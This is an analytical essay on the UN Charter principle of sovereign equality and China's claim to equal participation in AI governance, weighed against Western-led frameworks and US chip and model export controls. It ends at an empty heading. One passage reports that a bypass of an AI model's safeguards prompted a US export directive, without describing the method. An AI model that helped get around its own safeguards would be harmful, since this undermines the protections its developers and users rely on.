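# Sovereign Equality and China's Claim to Equal Participation in AI Rule-Making

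## What does sovereign equality mean in the UN Charter?

Sovereign equality is the principle that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size or power. The Chinese government and scholars at Tsinghua University apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that every state has an equal right to develop AI and an equal share in setting the rules for it, and that the frameworks led by Western governments deny both. How far the principle supports their argument depends first on what it means in its legal basis, the UN Charter of 1945.

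### Article 2(1) and its drafting

Under Article 2(1) of its Charter, the United Nations is based on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter does not define the phrase.

The idea was already old in 1945. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) trace it to Hugo Grotius, Samuel Pufendorf and Emer de Vattel, jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Vattel wrote in 1758 that "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", and that a small republic is as sovereign as a great kingdom. Koskenniemi and Kari show in *Sovereign Equality* (2020), a history of the principle, that in practice this equality was mostly for Europeans. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, did not rest on the principle either. In 1919 Japan asked for a clause in the League's Covenant on equal treatment regardless of race or nationality. The proposal failed because the vote was not unanimous, even after Japan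 had cut it down to a phrase in the preamble.

The wording of Article 2(1) comes from the Second World War. On 30 October 1943 the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, together with the Chinese ambassador in Moscow, signed a declaration that the United Nations later reprinted as *The Moscow Declaration on General Security*. Its fourth point called for a general international organization resting on "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving States" and open to all of them, "large and small". China was therefore one of the four governments that wrote the phrase into the plans for the UN. (This was the Republic of China. The People's Republic, founded in 1949, took over the Chinese seat at the UN only in 1971.)

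Fifty governments then negotiated the Charter in San Francisco between April and June 1945. A subcommittee there explained what it took sovereign equality to mean, and its report is the nearest thing to an official definition from the time. It has four elements:

- States are juridically equal, meaning equal in law.
- Each state enjoys the rights that come with full sovereignty.
- Other states must respect its personality (its existence as a legal person), its territory and its political independence.
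- Each state must faithfully carry out its own international obligations.

Voting does not appear in this list, and neither does a seat in negotiations.

By 1970, most UN members had played no part in drafting the Charter, many because they had been colonies in 1945. They wanted a restatement that would suit them better, so the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970). It expands the four elements to six, but Koskenniemi and Kari find only one real addition: each state's right "freely to choose and develop its political, social, economic and cultural systems". That clause came from the drafts of the socialist and developing countries. A General Assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, but this one has unusual weight because members adopted it unanimously and the International Court of Justice has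 since treated their support for it as evidence of what customary law requires.

The drafters' omissions matter at least as much here. Several proposals fell short of consensus, so the committee could only list them for the General Assembly. The most contested would have included a state's right to dispose of its own natural resources. Another would have included equal participation in international institutions and multilateral treaties, which is very close to what China now asks for in AI. States could not agree to read equal participation into sovereign equality, but many plainly favored it, so the failure does not prove that states rejected the idea.

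### Equality before the law and equality in making it

The failed proposal and the successful clauses concern different kinds of equality. Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, gives them names. Formal equality is equality before the law: the same rules apply to every state, and each can hold and defend legal rights. Legislative equality is an equal part for every state in making international rules, through consent or an equal vote. (Simpson has a third category, for a state's right to exist under a government of its own choosing, and the 1970 clause on free choice of system fits best there.)

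Formal equality can matter a good deal. In 1989 Nauru, a Pacific island of roughly ten thousand people, took Australia to the International Court of Justice over phosphate mining on the island. The Court followed the same procedure it would have used for a dispute between great powers, and Australia settled in 1993. Nauru's equal standing as a litigant did not, however, give it any more say over the rules that the Court applied.

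Before the Charter existed, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen recognized that formal equality might demand little. In a 1944 *Yale Law Journal* article prompted by the Moscow Declaration, he defined equality as the principle that states have the same rights and duties under the same conditions. Under this definition, a rule that gives great powers a privilege still treats all states alike, because any state would have the privilege if it were a great power. Kelsen concluded that equality in this sense is compatible with almost any hierarchy. He thought people usually use the term to mean a state's autonomy, its freedom from obligations it has not accepted. But a state can use that freedom to sign a treaty that lets a majority outvote it later.

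Koskenniemi and Kari recount that Kelsen wanted the new organization to be centred on a court with compulsory jurisdiction over every state. Such a court would have made formal equality much stronger, but none was created. The International Court of Justice can still hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

Other lawyers of the period disagreed about whether equality before the law brings an equal role in institutions. The United Nations' *Preparatory Study Concerning a Draft Declaration on the Rights and Duties of States* (1948) collected their drafts. The Chilean jurist Alejandro Alvarez wrote in 1931 that juridical equality "does not necessarily confer the right of equal co-operation" in setting up and running international bodies. Another draft in the collection requires all states to take an equal part in creating and regulating such institutions, with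 exceptions only for states better fitted to render a particular service. The wider reading therefore predates China's recent claim. It was a respectable position among international lawyers before the UN existed, though the San Francisco definition did not adopt it.

### What consent protects

One part of legislative equality is firmly law. A treaty binds a state only if that state agrees to it, a rule that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified in 1969. If forty states sign a convention on AI, a state that refuses to join has no obligations under it, whether it is large or small. But customary law can bind a state that never expressly accepted it, unless the state objected persistently while the custom was forming, and UN members have agreed in advance to carry out Security Council decisions.

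The requirement of consent does not entitle a state to help negotiate a treaty. The forty states may settle every clause without the forty-first, then offer it the finished text to sign or leave. Countries that gained independence after 1945 were in this position with the Charter itself. They consented to it when they joined, so in law nobody imposed it on them, but they had missed the negotiation, and the founders had made the text very hard to change. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement among European and North American states, came a little closer to a right to participate. It listed under sovereign equality a right "to belong or not to belong to international organizations", but even that reads more naturally as a freedom to join or stay out than as a duty on existing members to let others in.

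People and governments use the word "right" for both liberties and claims. The distinction goes back to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, and much of the dispute over AI depends on it. A liberty is freedom to do something without breaking a duty, while a claim is a right that puts a duty on someone else. If no law forbids a woman to open a bakery, she has a liberty to open one, but the mill need not sell her flour and the bakery across the road need not make room for her. Once she signs a contract with the mill, she has a claim to the flour, and the mill wrongs her if it fails to deliver.

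Some lawyers would use the word "right" only for claims that others have a duty to respect. Panama's draft declaration on the rights and duties of states, which was the basis of the United Nations study, had an article under which one state's right creates a duty for all other states to respect it. Greece thought the article was out of place and asked for it to be deleted.

The 1970 Declaration contains both liberties and claims. A state's free choice of a political and economic system is a liberty protected by a claim, because other states have a duty not to interfere. The UN General Assembly also forbade economic or political measures to coerce a state into subordinating "the exercise of its sovereign rights". The language on help and sharing is weaker. States have a duty to co-operate for peace and for economic stability and progress in general, but in science and technology they only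 "should co-operate". A state that wants to build its own AI systems can therefore cite a liberty fairly easily, but if it wants others to supply the chips, it needs a claim, which the word "should" only weakly supports.

### Inequality by agreement

The Charter proclaims sovereign equality, but it also allows any one of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) to block a decision alone. No other member has this privilege. In the General Assembly, by contrast, every member state has one vote.

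All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly with one vote each, so Nauru's vote counts as much as China's. A resolution on an important question needs two thirds of those voting, which is 129 votes if every member votes for or against. The Security Council has five permanent members and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms, so 178 states are outside it at any time. Its decisions on anything but procedure need nine votes in favor, and a permanent member can block them by voting against but not by abstaining.

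| Body | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, important question | 129 | 64, including all five permanent members | 0 | Adopted |
| Security Council | 14 | 1 elected member | 0 | Adopted |
| Security Council | 14 | 1 permanent member | 0 | Rejected |
| Security Council | 9 | 0 | 6, including all five permanent members | Adopted |

States have equal votes in the Assembly, which has less power than the Council. Outside internal matters such as the budget, the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, while the Council can bind every member.

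Smaller states foresaw this and objected. The Netherlands complained in January 1945 that the plan asked them to "perpetuate and legalise an existing de-facto position of inferiority". Turkey wanted the Assembly to have the final say on peace and security. According to Koskenniemi and Kari, the smaller states gave in because there was no other way to get the great powers to join. The Soviet jurist Eugene Korovin defended the outcome in 1946, arguing that the great powers' privileges matched their heavier responsibilities and served all states. By contrast, a Peruvian article, *Desigualdad jurídica de los Estados en la Carta de San Francisco* (1951), called the Charter's tribute to equality theoretical. Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for arrangements in which the great powers hold a special position that the law recognises and lesser states accept. In Simpson's account, legalised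 hegemony has existed alongside sovereign equality since the early nineteenth century.

States have agreed to other unequal rules besides the veto. Votes in the International Monetary Fund depend largely on a country's financial quota, which gives the United States about 16.5 percent of the total and China about 6 percent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including China, count as nuclear-weapon states, and all other parties must forgo nuclear weapons. Other unequal rules favour weaker states, such as the trade preferences for developing countries in the world trade system.

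Whether any of this violates sovereign equality depends on how much weight one gives to consent. By Kelsen's reasoning it does not, because every member accepted the terms by treaty. The Dutch complaint suggests that small states did not consent very freely, since their choice was between the veto and no organization at all. Either way, it is hard to argue that Article 2(1) requires an equal vote in every rule-making body when the Charter itself creates one with unequal votes. Such a body still needs the agreement of the states it is meant to bind.

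### China's earlier use of the principle

The People's Republic was appealing to sovereign equality long before it had a seat at the UN. The Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India wrote into a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet, are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. They served mainly to tell other governments to keep out. Cyber sovereignty, which a Chinese government white paper set out in 2010, has the same defensive purpose. It holds that each state may govern the internet on its territory as it sees fit. American and European critics reply that it gives cover to censorship, and that the engineers, companies and civic groups who keep the internet working should also have a say in running it. In a speech at Wuzhen in December 2015,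 China's president, Xi Jinping, went further. He argued that the Charter's principle of sovereign equality extends to cyberspace, and that it gives states the right to choose their own model of internet regulation and the right to take part in international cyberspace governance on an equal footing. The first right resembles the clause that states added in 1970, and the second resembles the proposal on which they could not agree. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 makes a similar demand for equal participation in governing AI.

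## What do China and Tsinghua scholars claim about AI?

Xi announced the 2023 Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of building and financing infrastructure abroad. Five days later China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked for the Initiative to be circulated as a General Assembly document under five agenda items, including ones on biological weapons and cybercrime. The Assembly does not vote on texts circulated this way, so the UN document number does not mean that other states agree with the Initiative.

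### The 2023 Initiative

The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) makes eleven proposals. Most would cause little argument anywhere, such as those to protect personal data, keep AI under human control and stop terrorists from misusing it. Equality between states comes up mainly in two proposals, one on developing AI and one on governing it.

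China proposes that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of size dates back to the Moscow Declaration, but social system probably matters more to China, because including it gives a state under Communist rule the same right as a democracy. China also calls on countries to share AI knowledge and to release AI technology as open source, so that anyone can use and adapt it.

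In the same proposal, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Diplomats at the UN use the latter phrase for sanctions and trade restrictions that one government imposes without the Security Council's authority. China named no country, but the United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before. A right to develop AI could, taken alone, be only a liberty, which few governments would dispute. China's objections imply that other states also have a duty not to obstruct that development.

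In the ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, China objects to "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and maliciously cutting the supply chain. The English translation omits "maliciously" both times. A government that restricts chip sales for security reasons could answer that it acts without malice, so the Chinese version leaves slightly more room for such measures. The difference is small because in both versions China also objects to creating barriers through monopolies and coercive measures, and neither version limits that objection to malicious cases.

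China wants developing countries to have more "representation and voice" in AI governance, and all countries to have "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in both developing and governing AI. The Initiative does not define these terms. Equal rules sound like formal equality, while equal rights in governance would be legislative equality or something near it. Equal opportunities require more than either, because a country with few engineers and an unreliable electricity supply can have every legal right to build AI and still have very little opportunity to do so. In the same paragraph, China asks for assistance to developing countries.

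China leaves fairly open how an equal part in governance would work. It supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but proposes no voting rule for it. Elsewhere in the Initiative, it favors "consensus-based decision-making". If that means a rule passes only when no state objects, every state, including Nauru, has the same power to block it. But China also writes of "broad consensus", which could exist even if a few states disagree.

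In 2023, China demanded equality in AI without giving a legal basis for it. The Initiative does not mention the UN Charter or its Article 2(1), and the phrase "sovereign equality" (主权平等) appears in neither the English nor the Chinese text. The Initiative does refer to sovereignty in proposing that suppliers of AI products should obey the laws of the countries they serve and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's affairs. China's internet policy uses sovereignty in the same defensive way.

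### How sovereign equality entered the argument

China's *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All*, from September 2024, puts sovereign equality first among five principles for international cooperation. The plan is meant to carry out a resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, which China promoted, 143 states co-sponsored, and the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously that July. China's foreign minister announced the plan in a speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). The speech does not contain the words "sovereign equality", but in it Wang called for a mechanism within the UN that would allow "equal participation and benefit-sharing by all countries", and warned that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony".

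The plan is mostly about aid. China offers ten actions, including joint laboratories, training for developing countries and ten workshops by the end of 2025. In aid, sovereign equality would mainly require donors and recipients to treat each other as equals, and it has little to do with who writes the rules. Backer (2025) is suspicious of the plan in *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)*, a commentary that reprints it. Backer points out that China lists cooperation between North and South and within the South, but none among the rich countries, and expects China to be at the center of the resulting system. Backer is interpreting China's aims more than the plan's terms, which give China no formal privilege.

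The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which came out at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July, also omits the phrase. Its thirteen points rest instead on "respecting national sovereignty", a weaker principle because a government can respect another state's sovereignty and still leave it out of a negotiation. The plan does treat the UN as "the main channel", and it supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. It also calls for lower technology barriers, but only for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". It gives no test for what counts as sensitive, so a government that restricts exports could apply its own.

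Sovereign equality returned later in 2025 at the head of the Global Governance Initiative, China's proposal for reforming international institutions in general. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, has reprinted the founding text as *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2026). In it China describes sovereign equality as "the foremost premise of global governance" and sets out what it takes the principle to contain:

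- respect for every country's sovereignty and dignity
- freedom from outside interference in domestic affairs
- the right to choose a social system and a path of development
- the right to "participate in, make decisions in and benefit from" global governance as equals.

Most of this has a counterpart in the San Francisco definition or the 1970 Declaration, except the right to make decisions as equals. That right resembles the failed 1970 proposal on equal participation, but China presents it here as part of the essence of the principle. China also leaves out the fourth San Francisco element, a state's duty to carry out its obligations, though it covers respect for international law under a separate heading.

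AI is one of six priority areas in the concept paper, alongside finance, cyberspace, climate change, trade and outer space. This connects the Charter principle to AI only loosely, and China did not revise its AI texts to match. When a UN commission on science and technology collected contributions on AI for a November 2025 meeting, China (2025) submitted the 2023 Initiative.

The strongest wording so far is in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office released on 17 June 2026. The government writes that the UN Charter enshrines sovereign equality as the first of its principles and as "the supreme norm regulating state-to-state relations". Sovereign equality does come first in Article 2's list of principles, though the Charter does not call it supreme. The government also writes that all countries are "equally entitled to participate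 in, deliberate on, and benefit from global ...". Deliberating is weaker than making decisions, which was the wording in the concept paper, but the difference may be an accident of translation.

The white paper also gives a reason for equal participation beyond the principle itself, which the earlier documents mostly do not. The government argues that countries trust one another enough to cooperate only when all take part equally, and that rules made this way will be more widely recognized and have a firmer legal basis. It adds that a few developed nations cannot be allowed to dominate. The white paper now places the 2023 Initiative's formula, "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", under the heading of sovereign equality and presents it as an aspiration of all peoples.

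The State Council Information Office discusses AI separately from sovereign equality. Under the heading of the international rule of law, it writes that AI governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics" and proceed "in the spirit of openness, shared outcomes, and equal rights". Elsewhere it lists China's AI initiatives, supports a central role for the UN and calls for human control over weapon systems at all times. It also names AI among the fields where governance has gaps, and accuses unnamed countries of stretching the idea of national security to hold back other countries' technology. But it never states outright that sovereign equality gives each state a right to develop AI or an equal share in AI rules, so readers have to connect the general principle to the passages on AI themselves.

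The Chinese government says nearly 160 countries and international organizations support its Global Governance Initiative. But the initiative is broad and has five principles, so support for it is weak evidence that so many governments accept China's reading of one of them, sovereign equality.

### The Tsinghua scholars

Tsinghua University in Beijing has two institutes that work on AI governance, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Institute for AI International Governance. Their scholars often write for *China Daily*, a state newspaper, or *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party. Open dissent is unlikely there, so the doubts that do appear are more informative. The scholars also explain more fully than the official documents why unequal capability matters.

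In *Plugging the intelligence gap* (February 2024), Sun Chenghao of CISS and He Sijing of the Shanghai Association for AI and Social Development argue that AI tends to reward the countries already ahead. They say an unfair system of governance would widen this "intelligence gap". Their remedy is the Initiative's formula of equal rights, opportunities and rules. But they also think it "difficult to incorporate some countries of the Global South" into a single framework. Those countries differ greatly from Europe and America in technology and outlook, and have little experience of making AI policy. If so, an equal right to take part might do little for a government that has no one to send.

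Liang Zheng, vice dean of the AI governance institute, puts more of the blame on the West. In the *China Daily* article *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, Liang (2025) complains that Western countries have formed "exclusive circles" for ideological reasons, which keep many countries out of the discussion and erode trust. Liang supports "fair participation" within the UN and reports China's position that "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". Western governments usually defend restrictions on AI technology on security grounds, but under China's position a poor country's lack of AI is also a security problem.

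Xue Lan, dean of both the AI governance institute and Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, is the most senior of the group. Xue's clearest statements on equality are in *People's Daily*. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated an interview with Xue and two scholars from other universities as *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. In the interview, Xue argues that AI governance "cannot be decided by a few technologically powerful countries" and that countries should take an equal part in writing the rules, even though they differ in size and ability.

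Xue repeated the point on 20 August 2026 in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, written with Chen Ying of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Xue and Chen (2026) write that countries "all share the equal right to participate in global governance" and to make rules jointly. They do not want a lead in technology to become a lead in governance. To show the size of the technology gap, they cite the International Monetary Fund's AI readiness index, on which developed countries scored 0.68 in April 2024, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. They therefore want rich countries to provide training in regulating AI and negotiating international rules, as well as the technology itself.

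Xue is not very hopeful about the politics. In the interview that Tracking People's Daily translated, he says that the leading AI countries are competitors who do not trust one another, and that governments disagree about what the risks are and where to draw red lines. He also complains that the UN, the OECD and others have produced a "maze of rules" that overlap and sometimes conflict. Song Guoyou of Fudan University adds in the same interview that some countries with little AI are not keen to take part because they have yet to feel its effects. If Song is right, some of the states whose exclusion China protests have not been seeking to participate.

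In another interview, from late July 2026, which Pekingnology published in translation as *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), Xue thinks that perhaps only China and the United States now have the talent and computing power to build the most advanced models. He expects many opportunities for other countries to use these models and invent new applications. This is probably realistic, but it means that for most states an equal right to develop AI would, in practice, be a right to adapt what Chinese and American companies have built, at least for now.

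Xiao Qian, who works at both institutes, wrote *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026) in July 2026, after a round of UN meetings in Geneva. The article takes up the UN scientific panel's point that the divide in AI is increasingly about "who possesses the capacity to shape AI's future", and no longer just about access. Xiao lists export controls on chips among the barriers that widen the divide. The list also includes data localization laws, which require companies to keep data inside a country. This is more surprising, because China has such laws. Xiao grants that "every country has legitimate security concerns" but warns that global governance will fail if each country writes an entirely separate rulebook. The official texts put more weight than Xiao does on each state's freedom to choose its own path.

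Xiao had raised a related doubt in April while hosting a podcast with Wang Jingyu, a researcher at the AI governance institute. The introduction to CISS's *Global South, Middle Powers, and the Emerging Order of AI Governance* (2026) notes that more and more countries attend the global AI summits, but raises the question of whether they have gained any power over the rules or are "merely limited participants within a predetermined agenda".

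These articles by Sun and He, Liang, Xue and Chen, and Xiao contain neither the phrase "sovereign equality" nor a reference to Article 2(1) of the UN Charter. Xue and Chen come closest, writing that WAICO, the organization founded in Shanghai in July 2026, follows the Charter's purposes and principles, but they assert the equal right to make rules without citing the Charter for it. The scholars use the same language of equality as the government, but only the government connects it to the Charter.

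### The argument in steps

No single text contains the whole argument, so it has to be pieced together from several. A fair version has six premises and two conclusions:

1. Under the UN Charter all states are sovereign equals, and no norm between states ranks higher. (From the white paper by the State Council Information Office.)
2. Sovereign equality gives each state the right to choose its own social system and path of development. (From the concept paper that NUDT reprinted.)
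3. A state that falls far behind in AI loses much of its ability to develop and to keep itself secure. (From Sun and He on the intelligence gap and Liang on development as security.)
4. **First conclusion:** every state has an equal right to develop and use AI, and other states should not obstruct it. (From the 2023 Initiative by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.)
5. Sovereign equality also gives each state the right to take part and make decisions in global governance as an equal. (From the same concept paper as premise 2.)
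6. AI needs global governance, because its risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone. (From Liang and from Xue and Chen.)
7. A state's right to take part does not shrink because it has less technology. (From Xue and Chen.)
8. **Second conclusion:** every state has a right to an equal share in making the rules for AI, preferably through the UN. (From Xue and Chen on the right and Wang on the UN.)

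The first conclusion assumes that a right to choose a path of development includes a right to the technology that path requires. The texts leave this assumption mostly implicit. China asserts the right to choose, and the scholars argue that AI matters greatly to development. The second conclusion follows more directly, if one accepts China's description of what sovereign equality includes.

Each conclusion can also be more or less demanding. An equal right to develop AI might require other states only to refrain from sabotage, or also to sell chips. An equal share in rule-making might mean a seat in a UN discussion, a power to block, or an equal vote. China's texts support the less demanding versions more clearly. For example, giving developing countries more "representation and voice" could still leave them with less than an equal share.

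Neither conclusion shows that Western-led frameworks wrong anyone. To show that, China also needs the factual premise that these frameworks shut states out of rule-making or keep them from developing AI. The official texts mostly make this accusation without naming a country or a framework, and Liang does not name any of the "exclusive circles". Sun and He are more specific, pointing to American efforts to restrict China's access to advanced technology, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, and a semiconductor partnership among the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia).

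## Do Western-led frameworks deny states an equal place?

Most states did not help write the main Western-led rules on AI. Whether this wrongs them depends on how much the rules bind or affect them and whether they can join on fair terms.

### Who wrote the rules and who may join

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Six non-members, including Argentina and Brazil, adopted them at the same time, and other governments have done so since. The principles are recommendations and create no legal duties. In June 2019 the G20, to which China belongs, endorsed principles taken from the OECD text. China therefore voluntarily accepted principles that it had not helped to draft.

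The Hiroshima process is narrower. Brookings, an American think tank, dates it to the G7 summit of May 2023. That October, the G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that build advanced AI. Japan later set up a Friends Group for other governments that support the process. About fifty joined, and they can endorse the code that the G7 had already written.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has gone further and produced a treaty. It says its 46 member states drafted the text with the EU, five observers (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States) and six other states (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). The list does not include China, India or any African government.

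When the Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024, it announced that countries "from all over the world" would be eligible to join, but they cannot all join on the same terms. Under the treaty's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), only Council of Europe members, the non-members that helped draft it and the EU may sign. Any other state must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. A single party could therefore keep Kenya out even if Kenya could meet every obligation in the treaty. If Kenya did join, it would have no vote in the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which approves amendments, although no amendment takes effect until every party accepts it.

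The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not bind anyone yet. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members.

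The EU AI Act of 2024 is already binding law. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament wrote it, and other states have no vote on it unless they join the EU.

### The UN advisory body's count

The most cited evidence of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity. The body counted how many of seven non-UN AI initiatives each state belonged to. The seven were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe treaty, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. A state generally counted only if it had endorsed the text itself, so membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough.

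Seven states belonged to all seven initiatives, and 118 belonged to none. Of the remaining 68, 44 belonged to only one or two. The states that belonged to none were almost all in Africa, Asia, the Pacific and Latin America:

| UN regional group | States | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
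| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The figure of seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample includes a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's seven members could have belonged to everything in it. The figure of 118 is better evidence, but it also has limits. The body left out the texts most open to poorer states, which are regional initiatives and the UN's own texts on AI, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on ethics. Its sample ends in mid-2024. It also did not ask whether the 118 had sought a place, and Song Guoyou of Fudan University suggests that some may not have wanted one.

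China is not one of the 118. It belongs to the G20, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 along with India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and most of the large Western powers. Britain chose the guests for that summit, but later summits soon moved out of Anglo-American control. India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, where China signed the final statement while the United States and Britain refused. *The Global South's Voice in AI Governance* (2026), a podcast page from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, notes that the New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in a country of the Global South. Hosting gave India, at least, a good deal of influence over the agenda. However, the summits produce declarations without legal force, and taking part in one gives a government little control over any country's laws.

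The advisory body considered selective membership "understandable at an early stage of governance" but thought broad representation would matter more as the rules matured. It acknowledged that other states can support the OECD, G7 and Council of Europe texts, but doubted that this would bring in enough of them quickly. According to Brookings, all 193 UN members first took part in the same international AI forum in July 2026, at a UN meeting.

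### Rules for the like-minded

Western governments can reply, on fairly good legal grounds, that like-minded states may make rules for themselves. A treaty does not bind a state that stays out of it, so the Council of Europe does not reduce Kenya's rights by drafting one without Kenya. The African Union and other regional bodies also make rules among their own members, and few people think this violates sovereign equality.

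Defenders of these frameworks can also argue that any state can meet a condition about human rights. Unlike a condition about wealth, a government can meet it by its own decision, for example by stopping abusive surveillance. The treaty's preamble accordingly refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values".

This second reply is weaker, because the Council of Europe treaty sets no criteria that guarantee an outsider admission, and the existing parties may refuse for any reason. China could also object that values such as democracy concern a state's political system, which the 1970 Declaration leaves each state free to choose. But that freedom protects a state from coercion, and it is hard to read it as a right to join other states' treaties on one's own terms.

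China's better reply is that market power extends some of these rules to states that never agreed to them. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and in some cases to foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU. A Chinese developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must publish a summary of its training content, just as a French one must. If building one product is cheaper than building two, the developer may follow the European rule everywhere, and customers in Kenya then get a product shaped by a law Kenya had no vote on. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. EU leaders are open about this influence. When the Council of Europe treaty opened for signature, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported.

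Through the AI Act, the EU regulates its own market, which is an ordinary use of sovereignty. China does the same. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, and its 2023 Initiative proposes that suppliers obey the laws of the countries they serve. So China can hardly object to the Act applying to foreign suppliers who sell in the EU, though it might object to the Act applying where only a system's output is used there.

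The remaining complaint is about power. Nauru has the same legal right as the EU to regulate AI on its territory, but no large company will redesign a product for about ten thousand customers. An equal role in writing common rules would help Nauru, which is a good reason to want one, but states have never agreed that the UN Charter guarantees it.

### US controls on chips and models

China's complaint about the right to develop AI is mainly directed at the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The United States still blocks sales of the most powerful chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Among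 other conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of that chip's shipments to customers in the United States and must not delay American orders.

The controls also apply to Chinese companies abroad. A company headquartered in China could not avoid them by buying chips for an office in Malaysia, but it could rent computing power from someone else's data center there. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a license for chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H200 chip rates at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than developers use to train a leading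 model.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The US government says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), meaning that chips sold there may end up in China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so a Malaysian company may need Washington's permission for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without it. The five governments, like anyone else, have 60 days to comment on the rule, but it took effect the day it was published.

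The United States does not seem to classify countries by their political systems. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, into a favored group of countries, while Brazil, a democracy, is now among those facing extra requirements.

The US government also briefly applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The Commerce Department's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models,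 according to a Reuters report summarized in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic understood the immediate cause to be a bypass of Fable's safeguards, and considered the bypass minor. The government withdrew the controls less than three weeks later, after a joint review with the company.

This order treated foreign states more equally than the chip controls do, since it shut out Britain and China alike. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, found it absurd to ban Britain from the best models while favoring sales of advanced chips to China. The episode probably helped China's argument more than any Chinese document has. Governments that rely on American models learned that they could lose access in an evening, without a hearing. They still cannot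 be sure of their position, because the US government has since drawn up a framework for releasing new models but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Do the controls breach a right to develop AI?

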